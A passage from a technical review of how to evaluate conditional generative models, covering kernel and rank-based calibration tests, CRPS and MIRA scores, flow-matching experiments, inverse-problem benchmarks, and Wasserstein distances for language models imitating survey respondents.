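Swaps must also be able to change the statistic, which rules out the empirical per-condition distance. They do change the joint distance at a moderate condition weight, because its coupling can match outputs across neighbouring conditions.

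Chattejee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, study the same paired setting and propose a statistic that suits it well. For two pairs i and j, it uses a kernel k to compute

$$H_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)+k(x_i',x_j')-k(x_i,x_j')-k(x_i',x_j)$$

and it averages H_ij over the pairs in which c_j is among the nearest neighbours of c_i. With the simplest kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′, this is

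$$H_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')$$

The mean squared error squares the difference between each generated output and its reference, so it includes the variances of both. If we instead multiply each difference by the difference at a neighbouring condition, the expected value is the product of the two errors in the conditional mean, because the random parts of different pairs are independent. For a perfect generator this is exactly zero, however abruptly P(x|c) changes between neighbours.

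This kernel detects only errors in the mean. A Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between the distributions, and the average then estimates the squared MMD between P(x|c) and Q(x|c), averaged over conditions. For example, suppose delays are 1, 4 or 7 minutes with equal probability at every temperature. With a kernel width of three minutes, a generator that always outputs 4 has a squared MMD of 0.16, and the perfect generator has 0. The mean squared error ranks the constant generator as better, because its error is 6 and the perfect generator's is 12.

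Swapping x_i with x_i′ only reverses the sign of every H_ij that involves pair i. The tester can therefore run a swap test with this statistic without any new kernel calculations, by multiplying the existing H_ij values by random signs and adding them up again.

Chatterjee and colleagues obtain an exact test differently, by drawing extra outputs. For each condition, the generator produces M + 1 outputs, and the tester keeps one as a fixed comparison. The tester computes a statistic comparing this output with the reference, then recomputes it with each of the M other outputs in place of the reference. If the generator is correct, the reference is interchangeable with those M outputs, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 values. At the 5% level, 20 extra outputs are enough for the test to detect any fixed difference as the number of conditions grows. Chatterjee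 and colleagues also give a faster test based on a normal approximation, which is valid only for large samples.

They applied both tests to a network that distinguishes birds from cats in CIFAR-10 photographs. The condition was the network's predicted probability, the reference was the true label, and the output was a label drawn with that probability. In 100 repetitions with 1,000 photographs each, both tests rejected calibration every time at the 5% level. After they adjusted the probabilities using separate photographs, the rejection rate fell to between 5% and 8%. For cats and dogs, the rate fell only to between 13% and 17%, so some miscalibration probably remained.

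These tests are valid for every distribution but can detect only some errors. For example, the reference might depend on the thirtieth decimal of c while the generator tosses a fair coin. Neighbouring conditions have unrelated thirtieth decimals, so the errors cancel and the tests don't detect them. The tests also don't measure the size of an error in the data's units, such as minutes.

Sometimes the tester has only outputs generated at other conditions and loses the advantage of pairing. Comparing the outputs directly can then be misleading. In an example from Tabak and colleagues, the output given condition c is normal with mean c and variance 1 in both groups, but c averages −1 in one group and 1 in the other. The pooled outputs differ by 2 on average even though the conditional distributions are identical. For such data, Gao and colleagues train a new conditional generator on each sample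 and use it to produce outputs at the other sample's conditions. Their method requires each generator's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so it too depends on how well a network can learn the conditional distributions.

### Scores that work with one reference

Weather forecasters have long used proper scoring rules to score a whole forecast distribution against a single outcome. The expected value of such a rule is best when the forecast is the true conditional distribution. W1 to the recorded reference is not a proper scoring rule, but a small change makes it one.

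Suppose the output is a single number, and F_Q(t) is the probability that the generator's output is at most t. The distribution that puts all its mass on the reference x jumps from 0 to 1 at x, which the indicator 1{x ≤ t} expresses. W1 integrates the absolute difference between the two functions, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the squared difference:

$$W_1=\int|F_Q(t)-\mathbf 1\{x\le t\}|\,dt=\mathbb{E}|x'-x|$$

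$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int\big(F_Q(t)-\mathbf 1\{x\le t\}\big)^2dt=\mathbb{E}|x'-x|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|x_1'-x_2'|$$

Here x′, x₁′ and x₂′ are independent outputs for the same condition. The CRPS starts from the same average distance as W1 and then gives back half the average distance between two outputs, so a generator no longer gains by suppressing its own variation. For delays of 1, 4 or 7 minutes, the expected values are:

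| Generator | W1 to the reference | Half the distance between outputs | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 or 7 minutes (perfect) | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Always 4 minutes | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2, 3 or 9 minutes | 3.33 | 1.56 | 1.78 |

W1 prefers the constant generator, while the CRPS correctly prefers the perfect one. For any generator, the expected CRPS at a given c is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|x_1-x_2|+\int\big(F_P(t)-F_Q(t)\big)^2dt$$

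where x₁ and x₂ are independent references. The first term does not depend on the generator. The second is the Cramér distance between the two conditional distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. One reference per condition is therefore enough to estimate how much closer one generator is than another, on average over conditions. The perfect generator beats the constant one by 0.67 minutes, and with 100 recorded days the standard error of this difference is about 0.09 minutes.

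However, the tester does not know the first term, because estimating it directly requires two references for the same condition. An average CRPS of 1.33 minutes is perfect here but would be poor if the true delays varied less. The score can therefore rank generators, but it cannot show by itself that the best one is good.

The energy score extends the formula to outputs with many coordinates by replacing absolute differences with Euclidean distances. In the example with 1,000 independent normal coordinates, a perfect generator has an expected energy score of about 22.4, while one that always outputs zeros has 31.6. W1 to the single reference is 44.7 for the perfect generator and 31.6 for the one that outputs zeros, so it wrongly ranks the perfect generator as worse.

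To estimate the second term from a few outputs per condition, the tester should average the distance over pairs of different outputs. Including each output's zero distance to itself makes the correction too small, which penalizes variation again. With two outputs per condition, this mistake raises the perfect generator's CRPS from 1.33 to 2.00 minutes, the same as the constant generator's.

### Ranks, coverage and MIRA

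Rank checks can detect calibration errors without computing a distance. For each condition, the tester draws N outputs and counts how many are smaller than the reference. If the generator is correct, every count from 0 to N is equally likely. Too many counts near 0 or N mean that the outputs vary too little, and too many near N/2 mean that they vary too much.

Coverage checks instead measure how often the reference falls in a region that contains, say, 90% of the generator's outputs. According to Sharief and colleagues, the result depends strongly on the choice of region, and finding the smallest region with the required probability usually requires a density that the tester doesn't have. They also point out that rank checks usually treat one coordinate at a time, so they can miss errors in the correlations between coordinates.

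Ranks can be uniform even when a generator ignores its condition. For example, if a generator draws delays from the whole week regardless of whether the day is a weekend, weekend references get low ranks and weekday references get high ones, but the combined ranks are still uniform.

MIRA, whose name stands for "Mass In Random Areas", extends the idea to outputs of any dimension. For a recorded condition c with reference x, it works as follows:

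1. Draw N outputs from the generator at c.
2. Choose a random centre z, and draw one more output from the generator at c.
3. Define a region that contains every point at least as close to z as this extra output.
4. Count how many of the N outputs lie in the region, and call this number n.
5. Record (n + 1)/(N + 2) if the reference is in the region, and (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) if it is not.
6. Repeat with other centres and other recorded pairs, and average.

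The recorded value is the probability that a correct generator would have assigned to what happened. To see what the average should be, let λ be the share of the generator's distribution that lies in the region. The extra output, which sets the radius, is itself a random draw, so λ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a correct generator the reference falls inside with probability λ. With many outputs, the recorded value is then close to λ, and otherwise it is close to 1 − λ. The expected score is

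$$\int_0^1\left[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\right]d\lambda=\frac23$$

With N outputs, the expected score is (2N + 3)/(3(N + 2)), which is 0.639 for N = 10. A tester who compared a score from ten outputs with 2/3, the limit as N grows, would wrongly suspect a correct generator.

The score cannot fall below 1/2 on average, but it can exceed 2/3. In a two-dimensional test by Sharief and colleagues, a generator with too little spread scored about 0.62 and one with too much spread scored about 0.70. They also used 100 real images to compare two models that generate handwritten digits from labels. A diffusion model scored close to 2/3, and an older type, a conditional variational autoencoder, scored about 0.56. With 100 references the standard deviation of the score is at most about 0.024, so the gap between the autoencoder's score and 2/3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

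Sharief and colleagues state that a score of 2/3 is necessary but not sufficient for a correct generator. For example, a generator with too little spread for some conditions and too much for others can average 2/3. They therefore describe a stricter version, which keeps only the cases where the reference falls inside the region and checks the whole distribution of recorded values. They present this version as a sufficient condition, though it uses the samples less efficiently.

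But if the centres do not depend on c, even this version cannot detect a generator that ignores its condition and draws from the pooled references. Averaged over conditions, the reference and the generated outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so the counts have the same distribution as they would for a correct generator. Detecting this failure requires centres that depend on the condition, such as points near a prediction of x from c.

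## What have tests against known conditional distributions found?

A tester who knows P(x|c) can draw as many reference samples as needed for any condition. Some published experiments use this to compare a generator with the exact conditional distribution for hundreds of conditions. Others have a known target but seem to pool the conditions, or don't compute a transport distance at all.

### How matched noise can mislead a generator

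Cheng and Schwing study flow matching, a way to train generators that turn random noise into outputs gradually. Each training example combines a noise point z with a recorded output x and its condition c. At a time t between 0 and 1, the straight line from z to x passes through

$$x_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,x$$

A network learns to predict the velocity x − z from x_t, t and c. To generate an output, a numerical solver starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

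Plain training pairs noise with outputs at random. Many of the lines joining these pairs cross, so the network learns an average velocity at each point and the generated paths curve. A solver needs many small steps to follow a curved path, and every step requires running the network. For unconditional generators, earlier work straightened the paths by using optimal transport to pair each batch of noise points with a batch of outputs.

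This matching causes a problem when the model is conditional. Suppose the noise is standard normal, and the outputs lie around −2 when c = 0 and around 2 when c = 1, with both classes equally common. The optimal matching ignores c and pairs the lower half of the noise with the lower half of the outputs. Training for c = 0 then uses almost only negative noise, and training for c = 1 almost only positive noise. When the trained model generates an output, however, the noise doesn't depend on c, so half of the time the network starts from positive noise with c = 0 or negative noise with c = 1, combinations that were rare in training.

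The training noise still has the correct distribution when pooled over the two classes, so the matching does no harm when there are no conditions. Like a label swap, the skew appears only within each condition.

Cheng and Schwing correct it by penalizing matches that change the condition. For classes the penalty is infinite, which gives each class its own full share of the noise. For continuous conditions an infinite penalty would bring back random pairing, so they use a finite one, whose weight works like β in the joint distance. They set the weight so that, for a typical noise point, only about 1% of the outputs in the batch have a matching cost no higher than that of the output originally paired with it.

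### Two half-circles

Their two-dimensional test starts from noise in eight Gaussian clusters and generates points on two interleaving half-circles, called moons. The condition is absent, or names one of the half-circles, or gives the horizontal coordinate of the desired point. Cheng and Schwing report the squared W2 between 10,000 generated points and 10,000 points from the moons distribution, averaged over ten training runs:

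| Condition | Pairing in training | One step | Adaptive solver | Network runs, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 6.232 | 0.120 | 93 |
| None | Matched | 0.072 | 0.050 | 36 |
| Two classes | Random | 2.573 | 0.059 | 91 |
| Two classes | Matched, ignoring c | 0.483 | 0.462 | 33 |
| Two classes | Matched within classes | 0.048 | 0.018 | 59 |
| Continuous | Random | 0.732 | 0.028 | 94 |
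| Continuous | Matched, ignoring c | 8.276 | 2.143 | 42 |
| Continuous | Matched with a penalty | 0.077 | 0.013 | 90 |

With the adaptive solver, which chooses its own step sizes, matching improves the score without conditions but makes it much worse with them. The score worsens most for continuous conditions, probably because each value of c is then paired with noise from only a small region. Results for continuous conditions also vary widely between training runs, with an average of 2.143 and a standard deviation of 1.993.

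The score depends on the solver as well as the network. With two classes and random pairing, the same kind of network scores 2.573 when the solver takes one step and 0.059 when the solver is adaptive. The solver also changes how the pairing methods rank. Matching that ignores the condition c scores better than random pairing with one step but worse with the adaptive solver.

The poor one-step scores have a simple explanation. With random pairing, the noise at t = 0 carries no information about the output, so the best prediction of the velocity is E[x|c] − z. One full step from z then leads to

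$$z+\big(\mathbb{E}[x|c]-z\big)=\mathbb{E}[x|c]$$

A perfectly trained network would therefore always output the conditional mean if the solver took only one step. Real networks only approximate this, but their one-step scores for random pairing fall as expected, from 6.232 to 2.573 and then 0.732, as the condition determines more of the output and the mean becomes a better guess. Testers who want to know what a network has learned should increase the number of steps until the score stops changing, while those who want to test the generator as people will use it should use the same solver settings as those people.

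Cheng and Schwing describe a comparison with the whole moons distribution and do not mention comparing points within each condition, so the score is probably a pooled distance. A pooled distance of 2.143 is large enough to reject the generator trained with naive matching, but 0.013 is weaker evidence for the corrected one. A generator that swapped the half-circles, or one that replaced each requested coordinate with a random one from the data, would also have a pooled distance near zero. The continuous case is easy to check directly, because the horizontal coordinate of each generated point should equal c.

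They report no noise floor either. Two independent sets of 5,000 points from a half-circle of radius 3 have an average squared W2 of about 0.006. If the moons are about this large, as the one-step scores suggest, the floor could be nearly half of the best score in the table. That would not change the conclusion about naive matching, but it matters when comparing the scores of 0.028 and 0.013.

### Better pictures with the wrong labels

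The true conditional distribution is unknown for photographs, so Cheng and Schwing use two measures. For CIFAR-10, they generate 50,000 images split evenly among the ten classes and compute a pooled FID against the training images. They also run a classifier on the generated images and report its cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the requested class. Lower is better for both measures, and a classifier that gives every class a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of 2.30.

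| Solver | Pairing in training | FID | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Random | 105.5 | 3.34 |
| 2 steps | Matched, ignoring c | 64.4 | 2.53 |
| 2 steps | Matched within classes | 64.7 | 2.26 |
| 5 steps | Random | 22.0 | 0.55 |
| 5 steps | Matched, ignoring c | 18.2 | 0.62 |
| 5 steps | Matched within classes | 17.6 | 0.48 |
| Adaptive | Random | 2.92 | 0.28 |
| Adaptive | Matched, ignoring c | 4.14 | 0.37 |
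| Adaptive | Matched within classes | 2.90 | 0.28 |

With two steps, naive matching and matching within classes are effectively tied on FID. Naive matching is better by 0.3, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs, about 0.4. But its images agree less well with their labels, and this difference, measured by cross-entropy, is more than ten times its standard deviation.

The conflict is clearer with five steps, where naive matching beats random pairing by almost 4 points of FID but has worse cross-entropy. Cheng and Schwing find the same conflict on small ImageNet pictures generated from captions. With five steps, naive matching improves FID from 23.0 to 20.8 but lowers the similarity between image and caption from 0.076 to 0.071. In these cases, straighter paths make the pictures look more realistic when the solver takes few steps. In FID, which ignores the conditions,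 this gain outweighs the damage from the skewed noise.

With the adaptive solver, the two measures no longer conflict on CIFAR-10, and both rank naive matching last. Random pairing already produces good images with this solver, so naive matching has no room to improve them.

### Exact posteriors in five dimensions

Chemseddine and colleagues test similar training methods on an inverse problem, in which the condition is a noisy measurement and the output is the unknown quantity behind it. The unknown has five coordinates and comes from a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a random centre whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The measurement multiplies each coordinate by a small constant and adds noise. The posterior, which is the distribution of the unknown given the measurement, is then also a Gaussian mixture with a known formula, so the tester can draw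 exact reference samples for any measurement.

One experiment compares two flow-matching models trained on 10,000 pairs, one with random pairing and one with matching at a condition weight of β = 20. The comparison uses a smoothed transport cost, with a blur of 0.05, between generated and exact samples for each of 100 measurements. Averaged over three runs with different mixtures, the cost is 0.0278 with random pairing and 0.0217 with matching, 22% lower. Because the cost is computed separately for each measurement, it would be higher if a model mixed up the samples for different measurements.

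The advantage may come partly from the solver. Both models generate their outputs in ten equal steps, and Cheng and Schwing's results suggest that straighter paths help most when there are few steps. Testing both models with an adaptive solver would show how much of the advantage remains.

Chemseddine and colleagues do not report the number of samples per posterior, the variation between runs or a noise floor. The floor could be substantial here, because even with a perfect generator, two sets of samples contain the ten Gaussians in slightly different proportions. If the Gaussians are equally likely, about 5% of the mass has to move from one to another with 1,000 samples in each set, and about 1.7% with 10,000. The centres are usually more than one unit apart, so with 10,000 samples these moves alone add roughly 0.02 or more to the squared W2. Depending on how the software scales the transport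 cost, that is comparable to both reported scores. The floor would be nearly the same for both models, so it would not explain the gap between them, but it would make the relative improvement look smaller than it is.

A generator that ignores the measurement would also have been a useful baseline, because the measurements in this problem are weak. The largest constant is 0.05, so the signal in each coordinate varies by about 0.03 or less, against noise of 0.1. By a rough calculation, a typical measurement shifts only about a sixth of the probability from some Gaussians to others, so a generator that learned only the mixture would still put most of its probability in the right places.

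### When W2 depends on a few directions

Srivastava, Hazra and Dubbaku (2026), in *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems*, also use five unknowns with a known posterior. The condition is a set of 20 noisy measurements, each a linear combination of the unknowns. The exact posterior is a single Gaussian, and their networks output the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for each set of measurements. Because both distributions are Gaussian, the Fréchet formula gives the W2 between them exactly, without samples or a noise floor.

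They compare three training losses. The simplest reconstructs the measurements and uses a Kullback-Leibler penalty to keep the Gaussian close to the prior, the distribution of the unknowns before any measurement. A second loss adds supervision from the true unknowns in the training data. The third keeps the supervision but replaces the Kullback-Leibler penalty with the squared W2 to the prior. In one version of the problem the measurements determine some directions far more precisely than others, and in another the precision is more even:

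| Precision | Training loss | Error in mean | Error in covariance | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | Kullback-Leibler | 0.112 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| Very uneven | Kullback-Leibler, supervised | 0.092 | 0.016 | 0.101 |
| Very uneven | W2 penalty, supervised | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.079 |
| More even | Kullback-Leibler | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.026 |
| More even | Kullback-Leibler, supervised | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.030 |
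| More even | W2 penalty, supervised | 0.030 | 0.149 | 0.035 |

Ranking the losses by W2 gives the same order as ranking them by the errors in the mean and covariance in both versions. The order reverses between the two problems, so neither result supports a general claim about which loss is best. Srivastava and colleagues also use W2 to a reference posterior on validation data to choose the weights of the loss terms, which favours whatever lowers W2.

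The agreement hides errors in directions where the posterior is narrow. In the uneven problem, the exact variances range from 0.000025 to 0.2, and the widest direction accounts for 87% of the total. The network with the lowest W2 underestimates the variance by 22% in the narrowest direction and by 3% in the widest. The 22% error adds about 3 × 10^(−7) to the squared W2, while the 3% error adds about 5 × 10^(−5), over a hundred times as much. Yet the 22% error is more serious for someone who needs a reliable error bar on the precisely measured quantity. Dividing each direction by its reference standard deviation before computing W2 would weight relative errors equally across directions.

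In a heat-conduction problem with two unknowns, W2 and the covariance error rank two networks in opposite orders. The posterior has no formula, so Srivastava and colleagues take their references from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower sampling method that they run until standard convergence checks pass. For a representative measurement, the network trained with the supervised Kullback-Leibler loss has a W2 of 0.0036 and a covariance error of 24%, while the one trained with the W2 penalty has a W2 of 0.0044 and a covariance error of 10%. The error in the mean gives the same ranking as W2, at 0.35% for the first network and 0.71% for the second. A tester who reports only W2 would miss that the network with the better score has a much less accurate spread.

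### A benchmark without a transport distance

Krüger, Materne and colleagues (2026) measure something different in a larger inverse-problem benchmark, *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* They test four methods for designing gas turbine combustors. The condition is three performance targets: how evenly fuel and air mix, how much pressure the combustor loses, and how stable the combustion is. The output is a six-parameter design.

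A full simulation of one design takes about 96 core hours, so they train networks to predict its performance and treat these predictions as the truth. For each of 1,000 targets, every method generates one design, and the score is the average gap between the requested and predicted performance. With 100,000 training designs, the errors in the mixing measure are:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
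| Flow matching | 0.0029 |
| Conditional Wasserstein GAN | 0.0174 |
| Invertible neural network | 0.0200 |
| Bayesian inference with MCMC | 0.0595 |

Flow matching performs best on every measure and at every training size, except that the GAN has the lower mixing error with only 100 training designs. The prediction network's output differs from full simulations by 0.0131 on average. The errors in the table therefore describe how well each method inverts the network, and an error of 0.0029 does not mean that a real combustor would come that close to its target.

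These errors measure how closely designs meet their targets, which is only part of reproducing P(x|c). If many different designs reach a target, a method that always returned the same one would have zero error. Krüger and colleagues address this by generating 5,000 designs for each of 27 targets and plotting the distributions of the design parameters. The plots show that the designs vary, but there is no reference distribution for checking whether they vary as P(x|c) does.

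They could have built such a reference, because their networks predict the performance of any design almost instantly. A tester could draw designs at random from the permitted ranges and keep those whose predicted performance is close to the target. If the three performance measures are independent and evenly spread, and the accepted range covers 5% of each, about one design in 8,000 qualifies. Ten million random designs would then give about 1,250 references for one target. That is enough for a per-condition distance in six dimensions, provided the tester also computes the noise floor.

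### A sampler that beats trained models by ignoring its input

Dumbre and Dube's particle physics experiment shows most clearly how a pooled distance can fail in practice. Their models predict four properties of a jet from the properties of the parton that produced it. The dataset has one jet per parton, so P(x|c) is not known, but the dataset is so large that the pooled distributions are almost exact.

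The tests compare two trained models with a sampler that draws jets from the pooled data and ignores the parton. One model is a mixture density network, which outputs the parameters of eight Gaussians for each parton, and the other uses flow matching. The mixture network does worse than the sampler on all four jet properties in each of three random splits of the data. Its pooled W1 is between 3.75 and 18 times the sampler's, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence is between 3.65 and 22 times the sampler's. The flow-matching model does better than the mixture network, but it is still worse than the sampler on two of the four properties in every split. On the other two, whether it does better than the sampler depends on the split.

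Dumbre and Dube call this failure to use the input "conditional collapse." The sampler draws from the correct pooled distribution, so its W1 is in effect the noise floor for the pooled comparison. A trained model can at best match it, and any small error in the model's pooled distribution raises its W1 above the sampler's.

To measure whether the models use the parton, Dumbre and Dube compute the CRPS for each parton's recorded jet and convert the average into a skill score:

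$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{CRPS of the model}}{\text{CRPS of the sampler}}$$

The sampler has a skill of zero, and a model that uses the parton well has positive skill. Even a perfect model scores below 100%, because the parton does not fully determine the jet.

They estimate the highest achievable skill from the data. For each test parton, they find the 5 to 100 most similar partons in the training data and score the jets recorded for these neighbours as if a generator had produced them. Because the neighbours differ from the test parton, their expected CRPS can't beat the best possible value. They estimate that value by plotting the CRPS against the distance to the neighbours and extending the line to zero distance. The last column compares the flow-matching model with a simple lookup table that sorts partons into 17,280 cells and draws a recorded jet from the matching cell.

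| Jet property | Highest skill, all partons | Highest skill, within momentum ranges | Lookup table's skill as a share of the flow model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum relative to the parton | 3.5% | 2.3% | 91% |
| Mass relative to momentum | 28.7% | 10.1% | 99% |
| Offset in angle from the beam | 2.2% | 1.5% | 61% |
| Offset in angle around the beam | 1.3% | 0.4% | 85% |

Both trained models come within half a percentage point of the estimated limit on all four properties. Their scores are almost identical, although their pooled distances differ clearly. So for the jet's mass, the pooled distance ranks a sampler with no skill ahead of a network with nearly all the achievable skill. For the angles, the parton carries so little information that ignoring it worsens the score by at most about 2%. Half a percentage point is a large part of that difference, so the evidence that the models have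 reached the limit is weaker for the angles.

In the second column, which compares partons of similar momentum, the achievable skill for mass drops from 28.7% to 10.1% because much of the 28.7% comes from knowing the parton's momentum. That figure would be larger on a test set with a wider range of momenta. Reports of a skill score should therefore describe the test conditions, just as reports of a joint distance should state the condition weight.

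### Where the measures agree

The experiments differ too much to combine their numbers, but their designs can be compared:

| Study | Output dimension | Distance and scope | Conditions and samples | Noise level reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Schwing | 2 | Squared W2, probably pooled | 10,000 points a side, 10 runs | No |
| Chemseddine and colleagues | 5 | Smoothed cost, per condition | 100 posteriors, 3 runs | No |
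| Srivastava and colleagues | 5 | W2, per condition | 500 sets of measurements | Not needed with the exact formula |
| Krüger and colleagues | 6 | No transport distance | 1,000 targets, then 27 with 5,000 designs each | Not applicable |
| Dumbre and Dube | 4, scored one at a time | W1, pooled | CRPS on 200,000 test pairs | For Kullback-Leibler only |

The measures agree when a generator's failure is large enough to distort its outputs as a whole. With an accurate solver, naive matching scores badly on W2 for the moons and on both FID and label agreement for CIFAR-10. The measures disagree for two main reasons. First, a pooled score can be good even when realistic outputs are paired with the wrong condition, as with the five-step images and the sampler that ignores its parton. Second, a per-condition W2 avoids this problem, but errors in spread can still have little effect on it when errors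 in the mean are larger, as in the heat-conduction example.

None of the five studies computes both a pooled and a per-condition transport distance for the same generators. Computing both would show how often trained models have the large gaps between the two distances found in constructed examples such as the label swap. Cheng and Schwing's two-class test would only need to add a separate W2 for each half-circle.

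Noise floors are just as easy to add when the true distribution is known. In the moons and Gaussian-mixture tests, drawing a second set of references takes almost no extra work. Only Dumbre and Dube report a noise level, about 0.0002 for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compared with 0.001 to 0.004 for the mixture network.

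## What does the distance show when language models imitate survey respondents?

A researcher might ask a language model to answer a questionnaire as a 70-year-old Mexican woman would, hoping to save the cost of a survey. The condition c is a description of a group together with a question, and the output x is one answer from a short list, such as "very happy" to "not at all happy". The output has one dimension and a large survey records many answers for each group, so the tester can easily compute a separate transport distance for each condition. These distances also detect when the model swaps two groups' answers, an error that a distance computed on the pooled answers would miss.

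### Counting steps on the answer scale

Number the K answers from 1 to K, and let F_P(k) and F_Q(k) be the shares of the group and of the model that choose one of the first k answers. The cumulative formula for W1 on a line becomes a sum:

$$W_1=|F_P(1)-F_Q(1)|+\dots+|F_P(K-1)-F_Q(K-1)|$$

Each term is the share of answers that has to cross the gap between answer k and the next one.

| | Shares | Cumulative shares | Difference from the group | W1 |
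|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | | |
| Model A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both models misplace 30% of the mass, so they have the same total variation distance from the group. Model A puts that mass one step from where it belongs, and Model B puts it three steps away. Most studies divide W1 by its largest possible value, K − 1, which gives 0.1 for Model A and 0.3 for Model B. The scores below use this normalized scale.

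W1 does not show whether a model has the wrong average or the wrong spread. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) separates these faults by splitting the squared W2 into three parts:

$$W_2^2=(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2+(\sigma_P-\sigma_Q)^2+2\sigma_P\sigma_Q(1-\rho)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of answers after matching them in order. The first two terms are the Fréchet distance for a single feature, and the third measures the difference in shape. Model A's squared W2 of 0.30 consists of 0.09 for the average, 0.05 for the spread and 0.16 for the shape. Model B's is 1.10, of which 0.81 comes from the average.

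Real models often give answers that vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated answers varied less than human answers on every survey item it tested. The shape of the distribution is often wrong too, so widening it would not fix everything. For 130 items in one large study, *Item-Mean Surrogates* reports a correlation of 0.40 between the skewness of human and model answers. In a simulation where the two differed only in average and spread, the correlation was 0.75.

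### From OpinionQA to fine-tuned models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced this way of comparing models with survey groups in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and used it to compare nine models with 60 demographic groups. They chose W1 because, unlike total variation, it accounts for the order of the answers.

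Telling the models which group to imitate improved the match only modestly, even though Santurkar and colleagues picked the best of three prompt formats for each question. Picking formats this way makes the models look better than they would in practice. One model, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single answer.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues trained models on 3,229 Pew questions to predict what share of each of 22 American groups chose each answer. They tested the models on 500 OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from a different survey, the General Social Survey (GSS). In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 170 experiments and tested them on 40 others. These models predict each participant's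 answer from a demographic profile, and W1 measures the distance between the distributions of predicted and real answers for each experimental condition and question.

| | OpinionQA | GSS | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| Best model with prompting alone | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.151 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.125 |

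The formula that Suh and colleagues give omits the division by K − 1, but their scores are so low that they probably did divide. On OpinionQA, their smallest model, Llama-2-7B, scored 0.173 with its best prompt, hardly better than treating every answer as equally likely. Fine-tuning lowered its score to 0.106.

Another test compared the model's predictions for one education level with the real answers from a different level, to check whether the model used the group's description. After fine-tuning, but not before, the distance grew with the gap between education levels, as it does between the real groups.

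In the experiments, fine-tuning brought the distributions of simulated answers closer to the human ones but made individual predictions less accurate. For Qwen2.5-14B, W1 fell from 0.205 to 0.151, while accuracy for individual participants fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model can score better on individual accuracy, as on mean squared error, by staying near the middle of the scale than by reproducing how much people vary.

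### A baseline that ignores the group

A uniform guess is an easy baseline to beat. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) use a harder one, which predicts the survey's average distribution for every group. They take four questions from the World Values Survey and divide respondents in five countries into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Their 164 runs cover several models, some fine-tuned, and two ways of obtaining answers.

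The baseline matched or beat the model in 157 of the 164 runs. The baseline's average W1 was between 0.085 and 0.152, depending on the question, and in 52 runs the model's error was more than twice the baseline's. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only current proprietary model in the test, did not beat the baseline on any question. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the survey's own answers to the question, but it has no information about how groups differ.

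da Silva and colleagues also tested whether the models make the right groups similar. They computed W1 between every pair of groups, once with human answers and once with model answers, and correlated the two lists of distances. The median score was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Some models made groups differ more than they really do, but seldom in the right places.

Fine-tuning can also move the error from one group to another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested three models on 63 demographic profiles from three countries. They fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik-11B on the five profiles it imitated worst, all of them older Americans. All five improved and the overall error fell by 16.8%, but the five profiles it then imitated worst were all older Chinese people.

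### Small groups

Even with one-dimensional answers, sampling noise alone can produce a substantial distance for narrow groups with few respondents. Suppose a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a model gives exactly 50% to each answer. With 1,000 respondents the average W1 is about 0.013, but with 20, the minimum that da Silva and colleagues require, it is about 0.09. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) requires 30 respondents when it compares real groups with each other. Two samples of 30 from groups with identical views would still be about 0.10 apart on average on such a question, and averaging over hundreds of questions would not remove this bias.

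The floor also differs between groups. In Suh and colleagues' data, it is 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who did not finish high school.

The groups in da Silva and colleagues' study average about 39 respondents. On the yes-or-no question about trusting other people, a perfect model that gave one answer per respondent would score up to about 0.09, only modestly better than the average-distribution baseline's 0.13. Six of the seven runs that beat the baseline used probabilities read directly from the model, which have no sampling error of their own.

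The floor of 0.125 in the experiments is surprisingly high. The full dataset averages about 480 answers for each combination of condition and question, which should give a floor below 0.02. A floor of 0.125 would mean that a typical comparison has at most about ten answers, so many of the test comparisons probably involve very few people.

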